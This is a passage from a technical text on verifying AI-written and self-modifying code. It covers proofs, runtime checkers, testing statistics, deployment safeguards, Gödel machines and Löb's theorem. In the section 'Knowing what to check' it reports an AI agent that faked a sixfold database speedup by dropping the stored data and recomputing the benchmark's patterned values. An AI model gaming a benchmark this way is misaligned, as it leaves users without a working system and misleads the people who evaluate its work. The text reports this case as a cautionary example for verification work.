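AI can also find bugs with less work than a formal proof requires. Logic bugs violate a program's implicit rules without necessarily crashing it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four methods of finding them and reports that the simplest worked best. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, the top two were code review by an AI agent and informal proof, in which the model argues in ordinary prose that the code is correct. Any step the model can't justify points to a possible bug.

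For example, Claude tried to prove that Rust code without the `unsafe` keyword never accesses invalid memory. It found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after the system has freed it. The fault had been in the Rust compiler for more than seven years. Informal proofs can also be wrong, as Claude's was about the Mandelbrot programs, so one that appears to succeed doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. But a team that only wants to find bugs may not need a formal proof, and the seven-bug experiment doesn't compare formal proof with these methods that take less work.

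In another part of the study, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. CPython has no such description of its own, so someone had to write one, and the proof could not rule out errors in it. The researchers therefore ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. This mainly tested the description, since the proof already tied the new interpreter to it. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

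### Proofs about programs and proofs about copies

The same study went beyond crashes in one more case. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for the zlib format. Lean-zip, a separate project, took a different route. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI proved the following theorem, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents:

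decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every input under 1 GiB and every compression level. In a later form from Lean (2026), the caller chooses the size limit.

For a user, this means that lean-zip never corrupts a file that it compresses and then restores. This is a far stronger result than the absence of crashes, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can open lean-zip's files, so users depend on tests or further proofs for that. And it covers only the code written in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that later fuzzing found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime underneath.

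Unlike lean-zip's proof, many AI-written proofs are about a copy of the program rather than the program that runs. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions from C into Lean, line by line, and prove theorems about the translations. By November 2026 they had 4,071 accepted functions and 613,318 lines of Lean, which covered 16% of CPython. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory when someone runs ordinary Python code.

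One of the translated functions shows how a copy can go wrong. It calculates how many numbers there are in a range such as 0, 3, 6, 9, which starts at lo = 0, stops before hi = 10 and goes up in steps of 3:

1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step = 1 + 9 / 3 = 4

C does this arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero when they pass their largest value, but whole numbers in Lean have no upper limit. If the Lean copy used Lean's ordinary arithmetic, a theorem could be true of the copy but false of Python for very large ranges. The copy therefore uses operations that wrap around as C's do. To catch mistakes of this kind, the project tests each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then an agent that didn't write the copy reviews it.

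Tests can make a mismatch between a model and its code unlikely, but only another proof can rule it out. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, has completed such a proof for one function. Its engineers first modeled the rules that ensure accounts can pay their fees, and proved a property of that model. In the process, they found a bug in the design before anyone had written the program. They later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, so the property also holds for the function.

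Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, reported that a couple of short prompts were enough for Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit and propose 16 fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real. They object that such a run finds errors without settling whether the code is correct, because Opus also chose what to prove and what to assume. More generally, they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, model and assumptions. Kleppmann had expected the same shift but thought it worth having, since a specification is much quicker to write than a proof.

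### How often models succeed

CLEVER is a collection of small programming problems that require a model to write a specification, a program and a proof in Lean. According to a May 2026 summary on ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. CLEVER's own scoring, which requires a specification to be provably equivalent to a reference version, accepted 81.3%.

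The two figures differ by about one problem in six. In those cases the specification seemed reasonable but didn't pass as equivalent to the one the test's makers intended. Some may be fair readings of an ambiguous description, but in a bank, a fair reading that differs from the intended one can still lose money, and a valid proof won't reveal the difference.

The 97% acceptance rate in Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that the best models now rarely fail at proofs about small programs. Success rates on short exercises are weak evidence of what it costs to verify large systems, and the Anthropic and Theorem study is better evidence. Because the checker rejects failed attempts automatically, even a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten can be useful if ten attempts cost less than an engineer's time.

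### Using proofs to make code faster

Proof can make optimisation safer. Engineers often leave slow code alone because a faster version might be wrong in some rare case, as happened with the rewritten ledger. If an AI system has to prove each new version equivalent to the old one, it can try hundreds of unusual rewrites and keep the fastest one it can prove equivalent. The engineers don't have to understand the chosen version, only the statement that it gives the same results. Proofs about compiled code extend this to hand-tuned machine code, which Leip names as one advantage of working at that level.

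Proofs can also cover the rules that an optimiser uses. LambdaClass' *Verified Code Optimization in Lean 4* describes a tool that speeds up mathematical code by replacing formulas with equivalent ones that need less computation. One of its rules breaks a large Fourier transform, a common operation in signal processing, into smaller ones. For 1,024 data points, applying the rule repeatedly cuts the work from about a million steps to around ten thousand. In SPIRAL, an older system, such rules are built-in assumptions, so an error in one would produce wrong programs without warning. LambdaClass had proved all but one of its rules in Lean at the time of writing.

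A rule needs to be proved only once, however many times the optimiser applies it. For a system that changes its code every day, this could take much less work than proving each change separately, as long as the proved rules can produce the change. They could not produce the ledger's faulty rewrite, because a proved rule for moving the read ahead of the write would apply only where the optimiser could first show that the two accounts are different.

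## What runtime checkers and continuous tests can detect

A runtime checker covers only the runs that happen, whereas a formal proof covers every run that its axioms allow. But the checker needs only a trace of the run and a property to check, with no loop invariants, model of the processor or access to the source code. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts runtime checking with model checking, which has to show in advance that every trace the system could produce is permitted. Deciding whether one particular trace is permitted is usually a far easier problem.

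Unlike a theorem about a compiled program, a checker can also keep working after the code is rewritten. An AI system can rewrite the transfer function any number of times, and a checker for the sum rule will still work as long as each version reports its transfers in the same form.

### Turning a property into an automaton

Many useful properties are about the order of events. For example, a ledger should process no transfer until it has loaded its balances. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, expresses such properties by adding words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic:

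(not transfer) until load

LTL describes infinite traces, but a checker can only observe the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore define three possible results. The property is violated if no continuation of the trace could satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation would. Otherwise, it is undecided so far.

Their method translates any LTL formula automatically into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads one event at a time and looks up its next state in a table. For the ledger example the table is:

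| Current state | On "load" | On "transfer" | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Satisfied | Violated | Undecided |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

For the trace start, load, transfer, the answers are undecided, satisfied, satisfied. For start, transfer, load, they are undecided, violated, violated, because loading the balances afterwards doesn't repair the mistake. The automaton stores only its current state, so its memory use doesn't grow over time. It also reports satisfaction or violation at the earliest event that determines the result. Bauer and colleagues tried the method on a collection of real-world specifications, and almost all the resulting automata had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

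The sum rule involves arithmetic as well as order, so separate code has to compare the totals after each transfer and report "balanced" or "unbalanced" to the automaton. The first "unbalanced" moves the automaton from undecided to violated. The automaton can never reach satisfied, because the next transfer could always break the rule, so it is still undecided even after ten years without an "unbalanced" report.

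### Safety and liveness

The sum rule is a safety property, which means that it forbids something bad from ever happening. More exactly, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If σ is a trace and σ[..i] is its first i events, then

σ violates the property ⇒ for some i, every continuation of σ[..i] violates it

Once a transfer has given Ann 30 from nowhere, no later event can change the fact that it altered the total. But the checker must read the balances at the right moments. Even a correct transfer lowers the total between its two writes, so a checker that read the balances then would flag almost every transfer.

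A liveness property, such as "every debit is eventually credited", requires something good to happen eventually. Any finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Suppose the ledger debits Ann at once and queues Ben's credit. However long the credit has been missing, it could still arrive, so the checker can't report a violation. It can't report that the property is satisfied either, because a later debit might never be credited. The checker is useless for this property because it returns "undecided" on every trace.

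A proof can settle this question with the kind of argument used to show that a loop finishes. If each pass through the queue delivers the oldest credit, the number of credits ahead of Ben's shrinks with every pass and must reach zero.

To monitor the property, engineers have to add a deadline, such as "every debit is credited within ten seconds". If ten seconds pass without a credit, no later event can undo the violation, so the new property is a safety property. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives a similar example from computer security. A checker can't detect that a user will be denied a resource forever, but it can detect a denial that lasts longer than a set maximum. Bauer and colleagues show how to build checkers for timed properties too, although the construction is more complicated.

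The deadline changes the property, because a credit that arrives after eleven seconds breaks the new rule but not the old one. A short deadline will cause false alarms on busy days, and a long one will let lost credits go unnoticed for longer.

A checker can usefully monitor some properties that are not safety properties. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle whether the property holds. "The total never changes and a backup eventually runs" is monitorable because a change in the total at any time would violate it. But a monitorable property can still have violations that no checker can detect. If the total stays the same but the backup never runs, the checker will never report a violation.

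### Information leaks

Some faults don't show up in any single trace, however long. Suppose an AI system changes the ledger so that Ann's payments to a shop receive the reply "try again later" whenever Ben's balance is above 1,000. Ann can now learn something about Ben's balance by trying to pay the shop. A checker can't detect this leak from the trace, because a busy server might have sent the same reply.

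Only comparing two runs that are identical except for Ben's balance can reveal the leak. If Ann receives different replies, information has passed from Ben's account to Ann. A checker cannot make this comparison because it observes only the run that took place. Schneider makes the general point that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs.

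A checker can still enforce a stricter rule that makes the leak impossible, for example that code handling Ann's payment never reads Ben's balance unless Ben is being paid. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The rule also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing. Before release, testers can look for leaks directly by running the new version twice with different secrets and comparing the replies, and a proof can cover every such pair of runs.

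### Checkers that block actions

A runtime checker can also act before the damage is done. Schneider studied checkers that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would violate a rule, as firewalls and many parts of an operating system do. Such checkers can enforce only safety properties, because they must rely on what has happened so far, and any other kind of property can be violated in ways that no finite part of a run reveals.

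Blocking would work well for the ledger. Databases can group several writes into a transaction, which takes effect either as a whole or not at all. If the checker compares the totals just before the transaction takes effect, it can reject Ann's self-transfer, so Ann never has the extra 30 to spend. The sum rule would hold even though the faulty code would still be running.

A checker that can hold back, drop or add actions can enforce more properties than one that can only stop the program. For example, it could withhold every debit until the matching credit is ready, then release the two together. It still can't enforce some safety properties because they involve events it doesn't control, such as a deadline passing.

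A runtime check can also block legitimate requests. Ann's transfer to herself was legitimate, and the correct ledger would have accepted it. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a weaker one too, and that the strictest rule permits no executions at all. Under that rule, a ledger would never create money, but it would also refuse every legitimate transfer.

### How many tests are enough

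Tests before release face the problem of rare inputs. Suppose a tester applies the sum rule to transfers between accounts picked at random from a ledger of 1,000. Whoever the sender is, the receiver will be the same account once in 1,000 times, so each test with a non-zero amount has a probability p = 0.001 of exposing the fault. The probability that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one catches it is

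1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a bug affects one input in 1,000, 200 random tests have about an 18% chance of triggering it (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰), and 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance. The same arithmetic may help explain why random tests missed five of the seven bugs that researchers planted in Anthropic's verification study.

The formula also shows what to conclude when every test passes. Suppose the true failure rate is p and n tests have found nothing. To find the largest p that is still reasonably believable, set the probability of such a clean run to 5%:

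(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests all pass, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a failure rate below one in 1,000, and a million clean tests support a rate below three in a million. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

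This reasoning assumes that the tests resemble real use. Customers may transfer money to themselves much less often than random tests do, or more often if a page on the bank's website makes that mistake easy. An attacker who knows about the fault will make only self-transfers, so their failure rate will be 100%. The attack on bZx worked this way, so a low average failure rate would not have prevented it.

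Frequent code changes also limit what live checking can show, because failure-free operation is direct evidence only about the version that was running. At 50 transfers a second, a ledger handles 4.32 million transfers a day. If an AI system replaces the code every day, each version handles no more than that, and the lowest failure rate that live use can support is about one in 1.4 million. Years of trouble-free operation under earlier versions don't lower that figure by themselves. Some of the old evidence carries over if a change leaves most of the program alone, but working out how much requires an argument about what the change can affect, such as an equivalence proof. A self-modifying system that accepts its rewrites on test results alone has no such argument, so it has to gather new evidence after each rewrite.

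### Extremely low failure rates

For most websites, one failure in a million requests would be excellent. Aircraft controls have to do much better. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be

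10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

or about 1.14 million years. This is how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as testers find and fix bugs, but reaching a target rate can still take too long. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an earlier experiment, where the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

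Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would be 1.3 years. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so tests can't outpace its real use by nearly as much.

Computing is much cheaper than it was in 1993, and running a million copies of the software on simulated aircraft would cut the wait for a first failure to about 14 months. But the result would support a figure of one in a billion only if the simulation were accurate enough to include events that rare, and editing the software would mean starting the test over. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

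A proof avoids this limit because it applies equally to rare and common inputs. But claiming a failure rate of one in a billion based on a proof requires the same confidence in its axioms.

### Detection in live use

Suppose the faulty ledger is deployed and handles 50 transfers a second, and one transfer in 100,000 is from an account to itself. The first self-transfer will arrive after 2,000 seconds on average, or about 33 minutes, but there is a 37% chance that none will arrive in that time and a 5% chance that none will arrive in 100 minutes.

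The detection delay is the further time between the violation and the flag. It depends on how often the checker looks, and frequent checks take computing power from the system they protect. If the bank has a million accounts, adding up every balance after every transfer means 50 million additions a second. There are several cheaper options:

- **Check only the two accounts involved.** The checker adds the sender's balance to the receiver's before and after the transfer. For Ann's self-transfer, the result goes from 100 + 100 to 130 + 130, so the checker raises a flag at once. It would miss a fault that altered a third account.
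- **Add up all the balances once a night.** This catches any change in the total, provided that the checker reads all the balances as they stood at a single moment. But about 43 self-transfers take place in a day, and some of the money may be gone by morning.
- **Check one transfer in 100.** Each self-transfer then has only a 1% chance of being noticed. On average, the first flag comes after 100 violations and nearly 56 hours.

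Engineers can also limit how many people a new version affects by using a canary release, which sends a small share of the traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the new ledger handles 1% of transfers, the first self-transfer reaches it after nearly 56 hours instead of 33 minutes. With a checker that raises a flag immediately, the canary release doesn't help against this fault, because one customer receives free money either way. It helps when detection is slow, and with a nightly check it reduces the expected number of bad transfers per day from 43 to fewer than one. It also protects well against a fault that affects everybody, because such a fault shows up quickly even in 1% of the traffic.

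Shadow traffic avoids harm to customers by sending the new version copies of live requests and returning only the old version's replies. The new ledger would work on its own copy of the balances. When a customer like Ann makes a self-transfer, the real ledger still holds 100 and the copy holds 130, so comparing the two exposes the fault even if nobody has written down the sum rule. Like regression verification, shadow traffic compares the two versions and flags intended changes along with mistakes, but it covers only the inputs that happen to arrive. The new version also can't send real payments to other banks during the trial, so engineers need a stand-in for those banks, which may behave differently from the real ones.

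For software written by AI agents, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends using these methods in order of increasing exposure. The new version first runs on recorded or simulated traffic, then on shadow traffic, then for a small canary group, and finally for more and more users, with automatic health checks and a tested rollback procedure.

They also suggest monitoring a program's assumptions as well as its results. One of their examples is a program for graphics processors that works until a driver update leaves it too little memory. The code hasn't changed, and a proof about it would still be valid, but one of the proof's axioms is now false. A checker that monitors the available memory could send a warning before the program fails.

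### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback doesn't repair the ledger's data, so engineers still have to find the accounts that gained money. If they have a complete record of the transfers, they can replay it through the old version and compare the balances. Rollback can also fail if the new version has saved data in a format the old version can't read.

Effects outside the system are harder to reverse. Once Ann has sent the extra 30 to an account at another bank, restoring the old balances leaves the first bank 30 short. A leaked password can't be made secret again, and a deleted file can't be recovered without a backup. Krentsel and colleagues would therefore limit an AI agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer its questions, and require a person's explicit approval for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

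How useful it is to check a property at runtime therefore depends partly on how much harm a violation does. If a new version sometimes sorts a list of payments in the wrong order, a flag after an hour is good enough. But if it sometimes publishes customers' account details, even an immediate flag is too late, so the property needs either a checker that can block the action in advance or a proof.

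### Knowing what to check

All of these methods assume that someone has found a way to tell right behaviour from wrong. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case where this assumption failed. An AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that stores and retrieves values by name. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test.

It had done so by no longer storing the data. The benchmark, the program that measured the database's speed, wrote values that followed a predictable pattern. The new version kept only the seed, the starting number of the series, and calculated each value from it when the benchmark read that value back. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts the story as Ion Stoica, one of the paper's co-authors, told it at a conference. Real customers' data would not have followed the pattern,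 so the database would have been worthless to them.

Krentsel and colleagues find two separate mistakes here. They admit that they hadn't thought to require the database to keep whatever values its users supplied, because it seemed too obvious. The test data was also unlike real data. Testing with random values would have made this trick fail but left the requirement unwritten, and writing down the requirement would not by itself have made the tests more realistic. The new version would also have passed a proof based on the same requirements and assumptions about the data.

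In live use, the problem would have been obvious almost immediately. A runtime checker like the one Krentsel and colleagues propose could record a sample of the values users write and compare them with what the database returns. But rollback would not have recovered what customers had tried to save in the meantime, because the database had never stored it. Shadow traffic would have exposed the fault without losing data, because the old version would still have been saving it.

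Testers without a full specification can sometimes use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between the results of several runs. For the ledger, they might require that a transfer followed by the same transfer in reverse restores all the balances. The faulty version fails this test when Ann is both sender and receiver, since her balance goes from 100 to 130 and then to 160. But it passes an equally reasonable test, that two transfers of 15 have the same effect as one transfer of 30, because Ann ends with 130 either way.

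Anthropic's December 2026 study of logic bugs, which often cause no crash, gives some idea of how much knowing the right rule helps. The researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them from the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. It succeeded if any input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

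The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with only the code and once with an added statement of the rule the bug violated. One of the four methods, symbolic execution, follows a program's possible paths using symbols instead of actual values and solves for inputs that reach them.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone (of 21) | Bugs found when given the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
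| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

The two methods based on reasoning about the code did far better once the model knew the rule, which suggests that finding the rule was a large part of the difficulty. A written specification would probably help less in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule they knew the code had broken. A real specification contains many rules, most of which the code obeys, and nobody knows in advance which one to suspect.

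Fuzzing found only one bug even with the rule, because the rule is of little use if the fuzzer never generates an input that triggers the bug. Symbolic execution did slightly better than the table suggests. The model identified 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. A runtime checker has much the same limitation as the fuzzer, except that its inputs come from real users, who may eventually supply the right one.

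Models are getting better at working out unwritten rules. When reviewing code without being given any rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Krentsel and colleagues propose that the agents that write a program should also write runtime checkers for its important requirements and assumptions. They add that people should review these checkers, because an agent that overlooked something in the program may also overlook it in the checker.

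A plausible rule can also be wrong. If an agent wrote a rule that every transfer must raise the receiver's balance by the amount sent, its checker would accept self-transfers in the faulty ledger and flag them in the correct one. With automatic rollback, the bank could then withdraw the fix and restore the version that creates money.

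## Self-modifying systems that must prove each rewrite

The strictest acceptance rule for a self-modifying system is to accept a rewrite only when a formal proof shows that it is good. The main argument for such strictness is that small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has a probability p of causing a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the probability that n rewrites in a row all succeed is

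(1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that 1,000 rewrites all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 rewrites, it is about one in 22,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and others gave this compounding risk as a reason to study systems that prove their own rewrites safe.

Testing can't easily show that the risk is low enough. For a 99% chance that 1,000 rewrites all succeed, each rewrite's chance of failure must be no more than about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300,000 tests of each rewrite without a failure. For a billion rewrites, it takes about 300 billion tests of each.

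With proofs, the risk of failure doesn't build up with each rewrite, because all the proofs depend on the same axioms. If the axioms are true and the proof checker is sound, every proved rewrite has the property. If the only risk is a 0.1% chance that the axioms are false, the chance that all 1,000 rewrites succeed is at least 99.9%. This holds only while the axioms stay true, and a change of hardware or customers could make one false.

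The 37% figure also depends on assumptions. If the system gets better at judging its own changes, so that the risk starts at 1% and falls tenfold with each rewrite, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1%. And if engineers can notice a failure and roll it back, it needn't affect later versions. The argument is strongest for failures that every later version inherits, such as damage to the acceptance rule.

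### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for a system that proves its rewrites. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

The initial program has two parts, which share the computer's time. One is a problem solver that deals with the outside world. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm and doesn't have to be good. The other is a proof searcher, which generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them. It starts with axioms about four subjects, along with the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability:

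- **Hardware.** These axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
- **Environment.** These describe how the outside world may respond to the machine's actions. They can be as loose as a set of possible probability distributions.
- **Utility.** A formula defines the machine's goal, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Related axioms state the rewards and the costs of computing.
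- **Its own code.** The machine has the full text of its initial program. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, so it can't add an invalid step. One instruction turns the current contents of memory into a theorem, which lets the machine use what it has observed. That includes the results of running a program, which is sometimes the fastest way to find out what the program computes.

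The search is for a proof of the target theorem:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep the old program at time t)

Here u is the expected utility from time t onwards, and t lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the searcher has proved the theorem, the machine waits until t and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can replace everything except a few parts of memory reserved for the hardware. It can even replace the axioms or the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that doing so is better according to the old utility function.

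The machine won't necessarily take the first improvement it finds, because keeping the old program includes continuing to search. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward a second and has a million seconds left. Rewrite A would double its earnings to 2,000,000 units but delete the proof searcher. If the old program would find rewrite B after another 1,000 seconds, and B would triple the original rate, then waiting would earn 1,000 + 3 × 999,000 = 2,998,000 units. The target theorem for A is therefore false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. A version of A that kept the searcher might pass, because the machine could still find B afterwards.

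### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, for every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem, making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines because the target theorem already includes this comparison.

"Globally optimal" therefore means optimal only relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial proof searcher and the computer's resources. The searcher and resources matter because they determine which alternatives the machine could find by waiting. The new program may not be the best possible one, and the machine may never rewrite itself at all. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still be false. With a false axiom about its customers, a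 Gödel machine could correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites can't undo the benefit of an earlier one, because the utility in the target theorem covers the machine's whole future. A proof that a rewrite is useful must therefore account for every later rewrite that the change makes possible. This requirement provides a strong guarantee but makes the theorem hard to prove.

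The guarantee doesn't fully answer the argument from accumulating failure, because utility is an expected value. A rewrite with a 99.9% chance of a large gain and a 0.1% chance of ruin could have higher expected utility than any alternative. The machine could prove this and make the rewrite, but 1,000 independent rewrites with those odds would have only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin. To prevent this, the designers would have to choose a different goal, such as one based on the worst case instead of the average, which Schmidhuber allows.

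### Improvements the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine with unlimited time must therefore ignore some real improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct an example. They call a program successful if it outputs 1 on a certain input. The old program outputs 0, and an automatic acceptance rule always reaches a decision on each proposed replacement. The new program runs the acceptance rule on itself and then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

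```
if accepts(old, new):
    output 0
else:
    output 1
```

The new program outputs 0 if the rule accepts it, which makes it no improvement, and 1 if the rule rejects it, which makes it an improvement the rule has missed. No automatic rule can avoid both mistakes on every program. A rule that requires a valid proof from true axioms never accepts a non-improvement, so it must reject this program and miss the improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any such rule misses infinitely many improvements. Their result doesn't cover a rule that consults a person.

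This example is contrived, and "infinitely many" doesn't mean "most", but ordinary cases are more of a problem. Suppose an AI system proposes that a bank's ledger keep recently used accounts in fast memory. The change saves time only if customers who have just made a payment are likely to make another soon. Axioms about the hardware and the code don't cover customers' habits, so the machine can't prove that the change is useful unless its axioms about the environment cover those habits.

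The other limit is time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs short proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If one of these programs could write the proof in f steps, the searcher finds it in at most a constant multiple of f steps, but the constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a given 15-instruction program gets about one part in 10¹⁵ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the search takes roughly 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years at a billion steps a second. For a 20-instruction program, the search takes about three million years.

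The machine may replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but only after the slower one has proved that the switch is worthwhile. Designers could also start with a better searcher, since the optimality theorem holds for any searcher. AI models that write proofs are far better searchers than anything available in 2003, as Claude's 180 million lines of proofs about open-source libraries show. They reduce the time needed to find proofs, but they can't prove a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms.

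### What exists so far

No one has built the full Gödel machine. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes the original as hypothetical and attributes this to an impractical assumption about what an AI could prove. Despite its name, Sakana AI's system replaces the proof with tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also uses tests instead of proofs in its approximation of the Gödel machine for coding agents.

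AI models can already write proofs, and small programs can check them, but there is still no useful set of axioms about utility and the environment. Proving that a program won't crash requires only a model of the processor, but a target theorem has to compare everything the new program might achieve in the world with everything the old one might, including through all their future rewrites. Nobody knows how to write axioms for an ordinary business that would make such comparisons both provable and true.

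### Löb's theorem

A further difficulty arises when a system tries to approve a successor that will make its own decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T can prove φ". Anyone who trusts T believes □φ → φ, meaning that if T can prove φ, then φ is true. Löb's theorem concerns what happens when T itself proves this:

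if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ

So T can prove □φ → φ, the claim that φ is true if T proves it, only if T can prove φ itself. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. A system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The derivation uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a ψ that is equivalent to "if T can prove ψ, then φ", or □ψ → φ. The argument then runs as follows:

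1. If T can prove ψ, it can also prove the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ. So □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ).
2. T can combine proofs. If it can prove both □ψ → φ and □ψ, it can prove φ.
3. If T can prove ψ, it can check that proof and so prove □ψ. Together with steps 1 and 2, this gives □ψ → □φ.
4. Add the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. The result is □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
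6. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ. Step 4 then gives φ.

The argument requires little more than the ability to combine proofs and reason about them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same reasoning makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences.

### Why a system rejects its own copy

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a toy model to show how the theorem is an obstacle. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y, whose code it is shown, as its successor. X is a winner if it and every program in any chain of successors starting with it accept the chocolate, and a loser otherwise.

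Suppose X accepts chocolate and follows the obvious rule for successors, which is to accept Y exactly when Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that Y is a winner. To an outsider who trusts Peano arithmetic, X is clearly a winner, because every successor it accepts really is one. Now X receives an exact copy of itself:

1. To accept the copy, X needs a proof that the copy is a winner. The proof must show that the copy never accepts a loser.
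2. Let N be a program that answers no to every question. N refuses chocolate, so it is a loser.
3. The copy would accept N if Peano arithmetic proved "N is a winner". The proof that the copy is safe must therefore establish that if Peano arithmetic proves "N is a winner", then N is a winner.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic would then prove "N is a winner", which is false.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the proof that X needs doesn't exist, so X rejects even a program identical to itself.

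The obstacle arises only when X has to trust in advance all the proofs that its successor might find. X can still use a particular proof it is shown, because it can check each step. Proofs like the one about the ledger's transfer function are also unaffected, because the prover works through the code line by line and never has to rely on another system's proofs.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a principle from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that a system should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. A self-improving system may well need this kind of trust, because a system that could work out all its successor's decisions beforehand would have little use for a more capable successor.

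### The suggester-verifier model

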